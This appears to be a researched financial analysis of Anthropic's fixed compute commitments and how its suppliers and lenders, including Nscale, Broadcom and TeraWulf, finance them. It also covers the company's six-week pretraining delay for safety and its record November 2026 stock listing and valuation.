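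Anthropic leases many of its chips for five years. Suppose that after three years a rival can rent chips that produce twice as many tokens for the same money. The rival could halve its prices and cover its chip costs as well as before, while Anthropic would still owe the old rent for two more years. Because that rent is fixed, Anthropic would bear the loss in the chips' value instead of their owner. Its policy of securing buildings first and choosing chips later helps only with chips it hasn't ordered yet.

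Anthropic could lose customers to cheaper or better rival models even if total demand doesn't fall. Such competition may have slowed its growth in the third quarter. Mowshowitz points to several Claude models that users disliked and an impressive release from OpenAI. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion that quarter, so customers did not leave en masse. A longer disappointing period would be much more dangerous, since most customers can switch whenever they like.

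Amodei expects competition to leave room for profit. He told Patel that the industry will probably settle at three or four companies, as cloud computing has, because so few can afford to enter. Their models also differ more than cloud services do. In Cournot competition, a standard economic model, a few firms each decide how much to produce and prices stay above cost. Patel objected that an AI company earns good margins only while its model is better than the alternatives, so it has to keep paying for the next one. Both points can be true, and they suggest that Anthropic could not safely stop training new models to save money.

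### Slowing down on purpose

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the delay as part of a wider effort to slow AI development enough to make it safe. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision.

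Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable, until its filters against misuse improve. Existing models stay on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), so neither decision stops current revenue.

Anthropic still has to pay for compute while pretraining is paused. At the rate of the next 12 months' payments, six weeks of compute costs about $8 billion. Anthropic would have owed this anyway, and it can use the machines for other work. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would spend the time on later stages of their training. If so, the pause would cost Anthropic less but also mean less. Rojas reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment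 and related projects, which suggests that at least some of the change is real.

The larger cost is delayed revenue. If revenue were growing by a third every quarter and all of it arrived six weeks late, sales at any later date would be about 12 per cent lower. A year that would have brought in $147 billion would bring in about $129 billion, a loss of $18 billion. The pretraining delay should cost well below that, because customers can keep increasing their use of current models. The release pause could cost more if it lasts, because it holds back models that Anthropic has already paid to train.

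Investors did not seem worried. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading, to $98.85. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also links the rise to the news. One day's trading is weak evidence of how investors view a six-week delay, and even weaker evidence of how they would react to a long one.

Nobody has published evidence that the compute contracts limited the delay or stopped Anthropic from slowing down further. It is reasonable to infer that they could, because according to the S-1 Anthropic must grow rapidly to pay its bills, and slowing down on its own would put that growth at risk. In February, Amodei told Patel that "the pressure to survive economically while also keeping our values is just incredible". He was talking about commercial pressure in general, and Anthropic had not yet signed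 most of its contracts. The fixed bills have probably added to that pressure.

Anthropic gives other reasons for not slowing down much on its own. Amodei argues that stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a coordinated slowdown would give developers more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that slowing down alone would sacrifice some. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as showing that Anthropic will not take most of these steps unless the rest of the industry does too. A company with no long-term contracts could hold the same views.

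Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost, but says that at other times it doesn't. The November delay supports Amodei's claim, since Anthropic announced it less than two weeks after its shares began trading and with $900.9 billion of commitments already signed, but a six-week delay is a small test. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, probably under an international agreement.

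A slowdown of that length could look like the stalled path, in which Anthropic's cash lasts about 22 months. But Amodei thinks businesses take years to adopt what AI can already do, so revenue could keep growing for some time without new models. This is more likely if every developer slows down, because customers would then have no better model to switch to. Anthropic would therefore find it hardest to pay for its contracts if it slowed down alone.

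Anthropic may also have to slow down under its own rules. Rijo quotes a new warning in the amended prospectus that the company "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its safety requirements. The threshold concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress, and reaching it could bring extra requirements.

Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. If it stopped developing new models but kept selling Claude, it would still owe the minimum payments and have far more compute than it needed. If it also stopped selling Claude, $131 billion would cover the compute bill for about 13 months, assuming it spent nothing on anything else.

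## Who pays to build the capacity, and what do they risk?

Anthropic's suppliers, their shareholders and their lenders pay for most of the building, and they depend on Anthropic's payments to recover their money. Nscale must raise at least $30 billion to finish the site it is building for Anthropic, and by early December 2026 it had reportedly postponed its own share offering until 2027. In another deal, Broadcom has taken on most of the risk by guaranteeing $29 billion of about $35 billion borrowed to buy chips for Anthropic.

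### From a signed contract to a working data centre

After Anthropic signs a contract, the supplier borrows against it, adds some of its shareholders' money, and buys chips, buildings and power equipment. A young supplier has little else to offer lenders, so they mainly want to know whether Anthropic will pay. Anthropic starts paying when the machines work. The supplier uses the payments to cover running costs and repay the loan with interest, and keeps whatever is left.

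Nscale plans to raise at least $30 billion in debt and equity combined, according to 东方财富网's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026), a Chinese news report. Under its contract with Nscale, Anthropic will pay up to $44.6 billion over six years, or up to about $7.4 billion a year. If Nscale borrowed the whole $30 billion and repaid it in six equal yearly instalments, it would repay an average of $5 billion a year before interest.

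| Interest rate | Yearly loan payment | Left for running costs and profit |
|---|---|---|
| 7 per cent | $6.3 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 9 per cent | $6.7 billion | $0.7 billion |
| 12 per cent | $7.3 billion | $0.1 billion |

Electricity alone could cost about $400 million a year, so Nscale would lose money at 12 per cent interest and make very little at 9. Its real position should be easier, because the building and power plant will outlast the contract. If lenders let Nscale still owe $6 billion at the end of the six years, the yearly payment at 9 per cent would fall to about $5.9 billion. Still, the contract looks less generous than it did under the earlier estimate of about $24 billion for the building. The $30 billion figure may be higher because it includes shared site works or interest during construction.

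If Anthropic stopped paying after two years, Nscale would still owe about $21.7 billion on the 9 per cent loan. The lenders could take the site and its two-year-old chips. If these sold for half of the original $30 billion, the lenders would lose $6.7 billion. Lenders usually insist that shareholders put some money into the project, because that money would absorb the first part of such a loss.

Nscale's filing describes four contracts with Anthropic, under which payments depend on delivery and on keeping the service available, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Anthropic, Nscale Talks on Second Computing Deal* (2026). 李's *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO*, citing Bloomberg's account of the filing, reports that the agreement could end if Nscale misses certain milestones or fails to supply computing power continuously. A lender to Monarch therefore depends first on Nscale building the capacity,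 and then on Anthropic paying for it.

### Nscale's postponed share offering

When Nscale (2026) announced its S-1 on September 18, it had $103.4 billion of contracts. Anthropic accounted for 43 per cent and Microsoft for 42 per cent. The total had roughly doubled in a month, mostly because of the Anthropic deal, according to The Next Web's *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026). Only $2.6 billion of the contracts were active at the end of August, so about 97 per cent was for capacity that Nscale had yet to bring into service.

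Relying on so few customers is common in this business. 李 notes that Microsoft supplied about 67 per cent of the 2025 revenue of CoreWeave, a larger American rival, and that Microsoft and Meta together supplied about half of the yearly revenue of Nebius, another rival. Unlike Anthropic, though, Microsoft and Meta have large profits from other businesses. In October, *Nscale eyes second $45bn deal with Anthropic after Microsoft setback* (Koopman, 2026) described talks about a second contract. A second $45bn contract would raise Anthropic's share of Nscale's contracts to about 60 per cent.

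Nscale has raised a lot of money for a two-year-old company, though little compared with what Monarch needs. *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that it had taken on more than $4.6 billion of debt in 2026 by the time it filed for its IPO, and had recently issued $3.1 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. A week later it closed the financing round at $3.36 billion, just short of its $3.5 billion target, with $1 billion from Nvidia still to come, according to *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point* (Stanciuc, 2026). In early September, The Next Web had reported that Nvidia was expected to contribute about $2 billion.

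In an amended filing in November, Nscale estimated a net loss of $1.69 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and put its debt at $5.52 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026). Subtracting the first-half loss leaves about $670 million for the third quarter, compared with an average of $510 million in the first two quarters. "We will require additional capital to fund our business," the company wrote, as quoted in Dina's *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (2026). Rijo reported at about the same time that the Anthropic build still had no committed financing.

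Nscale has not gone ahead with its share offering. On November 10, The Telegraph reported that executives were considering a delay, but Reuters could not verify the report (Reuters, *AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports*, 2026). The November filing left the price range blank. On December 3, people familiar with the plans said that Nscale was now considering the first quarter of 2027, most likely March (东方财富网, *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验*, 2026). The other Chinese report attributes the delay to shifting investor confidence in AI infrastructure and obstacles at Nscale's projects in Britain and Norway.

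Nscale reportedly hoped to raise up to $3 billion from the offering, a tenth of what Monarch needs. The offering could also affect how much Nscale can borrow, because lenders may want shareholders to put in enough money first. If lenders wanted shareholders to cover a fifth of the cost, Nscale would need $6 billion from them, and the offering could supply half. Nscale can borrow before it lists, so delaying the listing to March doesn't have to delay construction, but it leaves less time to make up any shortfall before the machines are due in late 2027.

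A replacement tenant would protect the lenders if Anthropic left, and there is some evidence that one could be found. After OpenAI withdrew from two of Nscale's projects in April 2026, Microsoft took over the Norwegian one and Google planned to take OpenAI's place in the British one. However, The Next Web reports that Microsoft and Google both passed on the Monarch deal before Anthropic signed it. They might be more interested in a finished building than in a construction site, but if Anthropic left because demand for AI had collapsed, they would probably have spare machines of their own.

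### The chip-lease vehicle

Much of the borrowing for Anthropic's chips is done by a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to borrow money, buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone announced the financing with Broadcom, which helps Google design and produce its TPU chips. The vehicle has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors, which pieced the arrangement together from the filings of four other companies.

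As long as Anthropic pays its rent, the vehicle can pay its lenders and Broadcom pays nothing. If Anthropic stopped paying, the vehicle could take back the chips and lease or sell them to someone else. Broadcom would have to cover any shortfall on the $29 billion, but not on the other $6 billion.

If Anthropic stopped paying before it had repaid any of the debt, and the chips brought in $14 billion, or 40 per cent of the $35 billion the vehicle owed, the total loss would be $21 billion. Each lender's share of that loss would depend on which lenders have first claim on the money from the chips.

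| Who has first claim on the chip money | Broadcom loses | Lenders without a guarantee lose |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders with the guarantee | $15.0 billion | $6.0 billion |
| All lenders in proportion | $17.4 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Lenders without the guarantee | $21.0 billion | Nothing |

The table assumes that the guarantee covers every unpaid dollar of the $29 billion and that the vehicle has no shareholders' money to absorb losses. Under any of these rules, Broadcom bears at least 71 per cent of the loss. Broadcom's exposure should shrink as Anthropic pays rent and the vehicle repays its debt, but $35 billion was only the initial amount, so later borrowing could increase it again.

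The chips would probably be hardest to sell when the lenders most needed to sell them. Fewer companies use TPUs than Nvidia's chips, and Google, the most natural buyer, would itself have lost a large customer if Anthropic failed. Lenders with a guarantee from Broadcom can mostly ignore this risk and consider whether Broadcom will be able to pay. Broadcom accepts the risk because the financing helps it sell chips that Anthropic might otherwise be unable to lease on this scale.

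Cape Fear Advisors found that Broadcom's regulatory filing refers only to "a customer", while its press release on the financing names Anthropic, so investors had to read both to learn whose debts Broadcom was guaranteeing. Details of the financing also appear in the filings of Athene, Apollo's annuity and life insurance business, so some of the money at risk may belong to people saving for retirement. If Athene holds mostly guaranteed debt, those savers depend more on Broadcom's ability to pay than on Anthropic's.

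### The landlord in Kentucky

TeraWulf is leasing a site in Hawesville, Kentucky, to Anthropic for 20 years and does not have to buy the chips, so it invests much less per megawatt than Nscale. Based on TNW's figures for Monarch, everything except the chips costs about $18 million per megawatt. At that rate, the 401 megawatts in TeraWulf's lease would cost about $7 billion. TeraWulf's cost could be well below that, because Monarch's figure includes a private power plant.

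TeraWulf, the landlord, gets its money back slowly. If it borrowed at 7 per cent and repaid the loan in equal instalments over the full 20 years, it would still owe 86 per cent of the loan after five years. A lender on a five-year chip lease would have been repaid in full by then.

In return, TeraWulf owns a data centre, which should keep its value better than chips, and another AI developer could move in if Anthropic left. But if loan payments took 80 per cent of Anthropic's rent, a rent 30 per cent lower from a new tenant would not cover them.

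According to Cape Fear Advisors, TeraWulf also has a direct claim on Anthropic because its tenant is the parent company. An Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom's quarterly fee, which could be a weaker promise unless the parent has guaranteed it.

### Investors that are also suppliers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic. They also sell it compute, buy its models and compete with it, a relationship that the S-1 describes as "multifaceted and complex", according to Forlini. Amazon's investment is the best documented. It put $8.0 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 it reported a $12.3 billion increase in the value of its private investments, mostly from Anthropic.

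Critics worry that when suppliers invest in their own customers, the money comes back to them as sales and makes demand look larger than it is. If Amazon invests $1 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic spends it on Amazon's cloud, Amazon can report $1 billion of sales, although the money was its own. If investors take the spending as a sign of Anthropic's growth and value Anthropic more highly, Amazon can also report a gain on its stake.

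OpenAI's 2025 accounts, as reported in the press, give some support to this. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that about 81 per cent of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft, one of its largest investors. But only about 9 per cent of OpenAI's revenue came from Microsoft and SoftBank, another investor.

About 80 per cent of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from business customers paying for what they used. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are business customers too, so this doesn't settle whether most of the revenue comes from the businesses that use Claude, as Anthropic's defenders can argue. The number of large customers is also weaker evidence than it seems. If about 250 customers spent more than $10 million each and another 11,650 spent at least $100,000 each, their combined spending could be as low as about $3.7 billion. A few very large buyers could account for much of the remaining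 revenue. American accounting rules would let Anthropic disclose that one customer supplied a tenth of its sales without naming that customer.

Anthropic's cash is better evidence. Before its share sale, it still had about $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised from investors, so it had used only about $10 billion of their money, net. It spent almost that much on compute in the first half of 2026 alone, so customers must have paid for most of its compute so far, though some of those customers were also investors. This holds even for sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces, because an outside business ultimately pays for Claude.

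Money from suppliers is also small compared with what Anthropic has promised to pay them. Google and Amazon have agreed to provide up to $35 billion more, about 15 per cent of the $231.3 billion minimum that Anthropic owes them for cloud services. The money could matter more in the early years. If Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon were spread evenly, Amazon's $15 billion would cover about 16 months of them.

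Nscale is part of similar circular deals, in which a supplier invests in its own customer. Nvidia sells Nscale chips, owns some of its shares and supports about $860 million of its lease obligations, according to 李. If the chips for Anthropic's building cost a third of the $47 billion planned for the campus, Nvidia's further $1 billion would equal only about 6 per cent of their cost. Nscale is in turn taking a stake in one of its own customers, Figure AI, a maker of humanoid robots that has agreed to rent up to 100,000 chips from it, as Deutscher reports.

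These ties probably explain only a small part of Anthropic's demand for compute, but they could make a failure much worse because the same companies would lose in several ways at once. If Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose most of the value of its Anthropic shares and a customer that owes it at least $110 billion. Amazon might also have bought Anthropic's newest shares shortly before the failure, under the financing it has promised.

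### The $77 billion of supplier financing

Forlini lists "potential financing" of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. The total of $77 billion is not cash that Anthropic can draw when it likes.

Anthropic can use notes to defer up to $42 billion in chip fees under its arrangement with Broadcom. Deferral would help Anthropic in a bad year but bring in no new money, and it would add to what Broadcom could lose. The notes and the $29 billion guarantee come to as much as $71 billion, though they may overlap if they cover some of the same chips.

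The sums from Google and Amazon would be new money if the revenue and capacity conditions are met. Amazon's quarterly report for early 2026 describes a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers capacity, and this is probably at least part of the $15 billion. Anthropic would therefore have access to more money as its bills from Amazon increased.

Amazon's facility expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing, in about May 2029. If revenue stalled, Anthropic's own cash would last until that summer, so it would have to draw on the facility before its cash ran out. Now that Anthropic has listed, Amazon would probably receive ordinary shares for any money it provided. That would avoid adding to Anthropic's debts but reduce its other shareholders' stakes.

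### How lenders price Anthropic's promise

Anthropic pays 9 per cent interest on any fees it defers with Broadcom, according to the exhibits to its S-1. The strongest large companies usually borrow at much lower rates. If Anthropic deferred the full $42 billion, the interest would be about $3.8 billion a year, and each percentage point off the rate would save it $420 million a year.

The rate is only a rough measure of Anthropic's credit standing, because Broadcom negotiated it as a supplier and might have accepted a lower rate in exchange for a higher chip price, or the reverse. The guarantee is better evidence. Lenders to the chip vehicle had Anthropic's rent and the chips as security, yet Broadcom also guaranteed 83 per cent of the debt. Without the guarantee, they would either have lent less or charged enough extra to make the guarantee worthwhile.

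Nscale had no company like Broadcom backing the $30 billion it needed, and its difficulty in raising the money may have had as much to do with its own short record as with Anthropic. Anthropic has since raised $81 billion from its share sale. That should reassure lenders whose loans end within a few years more than it reassures landlords who are owed rent in the 2040s.

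## How did the commitments bear on the stock market listing?

The commitments gave Anthropic a strong reason to raise money, and the listing brought in about $105 billion, enough to cover its payments until around the end of 2027. About a week after Anthropic put its commitments at $900.9 billion, investors bought more shares than it had first offered, at a higher price than it had first asked. The commitments clearly didn't deter these investors, but it's unclear from the sale whether the commitments raised or lowered the price.

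### From the confidential draft to the first trades

Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors in late May, partly to expand its compute, at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Four days later, it announced that it had submitted a confidential draft S-1, which gave it "the option to go public" (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI submitted its own draft a week later, according to Rolfes.

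For almost five months, outsiders knew the prospectus only from leaks. When details of the draft came out in late September, Almazora expected the listing after the American midterm elections in early November. The public S-1 still did not include a price or number of shares. Rijo notes that its fee table listed a placeholder offering size of $1 billion, about an eightieth of the final size.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Commitments as published at the time |
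|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Confidential draft | – |
| Late September | Press reports on the draft | At least $518 billion |
| October 20 | Press report on a newer draft | Up to $750 billion, including unsigned deals |
| October 26 | Public S-1 | Total left blank |
| November 2 | First amendment, with third-quarter results | $895.4 billion |
| November 10 | Second amendment, with a price range of $70 to $78 | $900.9 billion |
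| November 17 | Third amendment, with the same price range | $900.9 billion |
| November 18 | Pricing at $83 | $900.9 billion |
| November 19 | First day of trading on Nasdaq, under the symbol ANT | $900.9 billion |

Anthropic began its roadshow, a series of presentations to investors, on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026). It was offering 825 million shares, a number it kept in the amendment of November 17. The next day, it priced 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The sale broke the IPO record of $75 billion, which SpaceX had set in June.

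Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that the shares opened at $111.50, which briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. They fell to near $97 within about half an hour and closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The closing price was 17 per cent above the offering price but 13 per cent below the opening price. Employees may have added to the selling, because they could sell a tenth of their shares that day, according to Dina (2026) in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*.

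The price then drifted down. The shares later jumped about 8 per cent to $98.85 on news of the training delay that Amodei announced on November 30, which implies a price of about $91.50 before the news, some 6 per cent below the first day's close. At $98.85 the shares were 19 per cent above the offering price, and Anthropic was worth nearly $1.8 trillion.

### The money raised

Anthropic sold 956.4 million of the 980 million shares, for about $79.4 billion before bank fees. Existing shareholders sold the rest for roughly $2 billion. Anthropic sold all 155 million shares that were added at the last moment. Those extra shares and the higher price brought Anthropic about $20 billion more than it would have raised from the original offering at $74, the middle of the price range.

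Seven companies also agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares at the offering price if the IPO went through. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) lists Google and Nvidia among them. This brings Anthropic's total to about $105.4 billion. The banks also have a 30-day option to buy another 147 million shares, worth $12.2 billion, which they would normally use if the market price stays above $83.

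Part of the $26 billion placement therefore comes from Google, which Anthropic will pay at least $121.3 billion for cloud services. It is unclear whether Google's purchase counts towards the further financing it had already promised. Either way, the $79.4 billion from the public offering is better evidence of outside demand than the placement.

Anthropic didn't need to list to pay the $70.7 billion due under its commitments by September 2027, since it already had about $131 billion. The $105.4 billion from the listing is more useful for the following three years, when payments average $117 billion a year, though it would cover less than 11 months at that rate. It is about 12 per cent of the full $900.9 billion in commitments, so most of the rest has to come from customers.

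Being listed may help more than the first sale did, because Anthropic can now sell shares again fairly quickly. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, selling another 5 per cent of the company would raise about $75 billion. However, the share price would probably be low in the same conditions that would make Anthropic short of cash.

The reporter Oreskovic writes that the offering will help Anthropic invest in computing infrastructure to train its models, but doesn't cite any fixed sum that Anthropic has promised to spend on compute. American rules require a company to state the main uses of the money it raises, but let it describe them broadly if it has no specific plan. Anthropic's wording would matter little, because compute is its largest cost and money raised for general purposes would free other cash to pay for it.

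### Warnings to investors

American law makes a company liable if its prospectus leaves out something important to investors. Companies therefore list every serious danger they can think of, usually without estimating how likely each one is. About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1 filing cover risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

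The warnings about compute are that Anthropic may earn too little to pay its fixed bills and that its partners may not deliver the capacity it has signed for.

Other risks in the prospectus would hurt shareholders more because of the commitments. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns its dispute with the Pentagon, which has designated the company a national security risk, could lead customers to delay purchases or not buy at all. Anthropic also warns that the insurance industry may be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident. In either case, revenue could fall quickly, but Anthropic would still owe the cloud companies the same minimum payments.

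Investors therefore had enough information to worry about the commitments, but it is harder to know how much weight they gave it. Mowshowitz, who read the S-1 closely, calls most such documents repetitious boilerplate, and many buyers of a popular offering probably read very little of the risk section.

### Compute as a selling point

Anthropic also discussed compute when promoting the shares. One of the 11 chapters in the roadshow video on its website for the offering is called "Approach to compute". The site's financial highlights include a more than fourfold gain in compute efficiency, alongside revenue and customer numbers.

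The argument for presenting compute this way is that Anthropic was short of machines in 2026, so an investor who expects sales to multiply will want to know where the company will get more of them. Signed contracts are better evidence of future supply than a plan to buy capacity later.

Anthropic seems to have expected the cost to put off some investors. *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history* (Collins, 2026) quotes the company on investments "that may seem irresponsibly large at first glance". The phrase probably refers at least partly to compute. Anthropic uses it to present the spending as a sign of ambition, but a reader who doubts the growth forecasts could take it as a fair description of the risk.

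Secured capacity also distinguishes Anthropic less than the totals suggest. OpenAI has signed for about as much, and around $214 billion of Anthropic's commitments are conditional or can be terminated. The efficiency figure may be the better selling point, because it suggests that Anthropic is getting more out of each machine. If that continues, the same contracts could support much higher sales.

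### The $80.7 billion loss was not compute spending

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, almost five times its operating costs. Those costs, including compute, came to about $17.0 billion, based on revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million. Some coverage wrongly treated the net loss as money spent, including ABC News' *Anthropic announces price of $83 per share for IPO* (2026), which described it as "indicating the scale of its spending".

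Most of the difference came from Anthropic's convertible notes. The company records these loans at their current value, which rises with the value of the shares the lenders would receive, and it has to report the increase as a loss.

Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through a note that can be converted into 100 million shares, each worth $10 at the time. If the shares rise to $30, the note is worth about $3 billion. The company then reports a $2 billion loss, even though it has paid out no cash and its business may be doing well.

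The same thing happened in the third quarter, and the net loss for the first nine months of 2026 reached $104 billion, although the operating loss was only $1.3 billion. These paper losses should end once the notes convert into shares, and Mowshowitz argues that they had in effect already converted by October.

Converting the notes does leave other shareholders with a smaller part of the company, because it creates new shares. But the $80.7 billion has no bearing on whether Anthropic can afford its compute, which an investor can judge from the operating result and cash flow.

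### What a price of $1.5 trillion assumes

In June, Rolfes worked out what Anthropic would have to achieve by 2030 to justify its $965 billion valuation. Rolfes assumed that investors want a return of 12 per cent a year, so the company would have to be worth roughly $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion by then. If its free cash flow then grew by 3 per cent a year, the company would be worth about 11 times that cash flow, so it would need free cash flow of $120 billion to $135 billion in 2030. Rolfes also assumed that 30 to 35 per cent of revenue would become free cash flow, so Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion.

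Scaling these figures up in proportion gives a rough idea of what the listing prices assume.

| Price | Value of Anthropic | Free cash flow needed in 2030 | Revenue needed in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private round in May | $965 billion | $120 billion to $135 billion | $345 billion to $450 billion |
| Offering, at $83 a share | $1.5 trillion | $187 billion to $210 billion | $535 billion to $700 billion |
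| First day's close, at $97.17 | $1.76 trillion | $218 billion to $246 billion | $625 billion to $820 billion |

The method leaves out the cash that Anthropic already has and any that it uses up before 2030. The results depend heavily on the 12 per cent return. Investors who accept a lower return could justify the same price with much less revenue.

Revenue of $535 billion in 2030 would be between six and seven times Anthropic's October run rate. Goldman Sachs forecasts more, about $685 billion, but expects free cash flow of only $33.6 billion that year. That is less than a fifth of the amount the table gives for the $83 price. On Goldman's figures, the price makes sense only if cash flow grows enormously after 2030 or investors accept a much lower return.

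Most of the gap concerns how much compute Anthropic will need. Goldman expects compute to take about 58 per cent of revenue in 2030. Free cash flow of 30 per cent would then leave 12 per cent for salaries, marketplace fees, taxes and other non-compute costs. Costs other than compute took 43 per cent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. They should grow more slowly than sales, but their share of revenue is unlikely to fall to 12 per cent by 2030.

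Rolfes made a similar point before the public filing, in an interview for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. Asked about a valuation of more than ten times forecast 2028 revenue, or around $2 trillion, Rolfes said that Anthropic's gross margin would have to rise from an estimated 44 per cent to 70 per cent. Rolfes counts all compute as a cost of sales, so a 70 per cent margin means more than three dollars of revenue for every dollar of compute. By this measure, the second-quarter margin was about 52 per cent, above the estimate but still well below 70 per cent.

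The signed commitments are a fairly small part of these valuations, since payments of $117 billion would be about a fifth of $600 billion of revenue. An investor who values Anthropic at $1.5 trillion must therefore expect it to buy far more compute than it has signed for, or to earn far more from each machine than it does now. Such an investor is more likely to think the $900.9 billion of commitments too small than too large. The commitments are a serious worry mainly under forecasts so low that the shares would be badly overpriced anyway.

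### Optimists and pessimists

Needham, an investment bank, started coverage of Anthropic on its first day of trading with a recommendation to buy and a target of $150 a share, Dina reports. The target is 81 per cent above the offering price and would value the company at about $2.7 trillion. Banks that sell an offering must wait before publishing research on it, so Needham probably had no part in the sale and less reason than Goldman to overstate the company's value.

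Mowshowitz makes the optimistic case from Anthropic's accounts, arguing that the company is already profitable, has positive cash flow and has spent very little of the money it raised. In October, before Anthropic published the total, Mowshowitz estimated its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and expected it to need more.

In their article, Kahn and Sebastian Herrera describe a pessimistic case in which Anthropic "could get badly squeezed if business conditions change", because its bills are fixed and its customers are free to leave. They don't predict this will happen, and they acknowledge that sales have so far grown much faster than compute costs.

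Rolfes's June note includes both views, calling Anthropic the highest-quality AI company approaching the public markets but saying that the pessimists win outright on how efficiently it uses capital, because it had not generated free cash flow over its lifetime. This can fit with Mowshowitz's account, since Anthropic had used about $10 billion more than it earned over its history, even though it brought in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. But Rolfes wrote that Anthropic had "deployed" $126.8 billion of capital, which is misleading if most of it was still in the bank.

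| Case in June | Gross margin | Revenue in 2030 | Fair value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Below 35 per cent | $150 billion to $200 billion | $180 billion to $290 billion |
| Middle | 40 to 50 per cent | $250 billion to $350 billion | $550 billion to $875 billion |
| Optimistic | 55 per cent or more | $400 billion to $500 billion | $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion |

The offering price falls only within the optimistic range. However, these estimates are old for a company whose run-rate revenue rose by 72 per cent between late May and the end of October. If the middle range had risen as much, it would now run from about $950 billion to $1.5 trillion, with the offering price at the very top.

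In the pessimistic range, anyone who bought at $83 would lose more than 80 per cent. Anthropic would also have the most trouble paying for its compute in that case. To pay its suppliers, it might have to sell a large number of new shares at a very low price, which would dilute existing shareholders' stakes.

### Did the commitments affect the price?

The order of events suggests that investors tolerated the commitments. Anthropic raised the published total from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion on November 10, then sold 19 per cent more shares than planned at a price above its range. The sale took place in a poor market. The Business Times reported that chipmakers and cloud companies had been under pressure for weeks because of high valuations, the cost of AI infrastructure and the sudden departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

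But this is weak evidence of how the commitments affected the price. The $5.5 billion increase was only 0.6 per cent of the total, and investors had known since September that the sums were huge. Anthropic also published its third-quarter results on the same day as the $895.4 billion figure, so any reaction would have reflected both. Mowshowitz notes that prediction markets had marked Anthropic down by about 4 per cent when the third-quarter revenue figure first leaked. Nobody has published a similar measure for news about the commitments alone.

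Higher revenue is enough to explain the higher valuation. Anthropic's price rose by 55 per cent between the May funding round and the offering, less than its run-rate revenue did. At $83 a share, investors paid about 18.5 times run-rate revenue, compared with 20.5 times in May. Worry about the commitments could have caused some of the fall in this multiple, but so could slower growth or the weak market.

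Investors also had reasons to want the shares that were unrelated to compute. According to Oreskovic, Anthropic was the first company to list whose main business is developing frontier AI models. It set aside up to a fifth of the offering for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Shares were scarce because the offering covered only about 5 per cent of the company. According to ABC News, Nasdaq also changed its rules in May to let some large new companies into the Nasdaq-100 index quickly. Funds that track the index would then have to buy the shares at almost any price.

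The suppliers' share prices don't settle the matter either. A successful sale made it more likely that Anthropic could pay them, which should have helped their shares. Nasdaq futures were up nearly 2 per cent before trading began, and The Business Times linked this to better sentiment about AI stocks. But *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite closed down 2.3 per cent and that American indexes reached seven-month lows. Nvidia, Broadcom, Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent all have large weights in the Composite. If the listing helped their shares at all, other news outweighed it.

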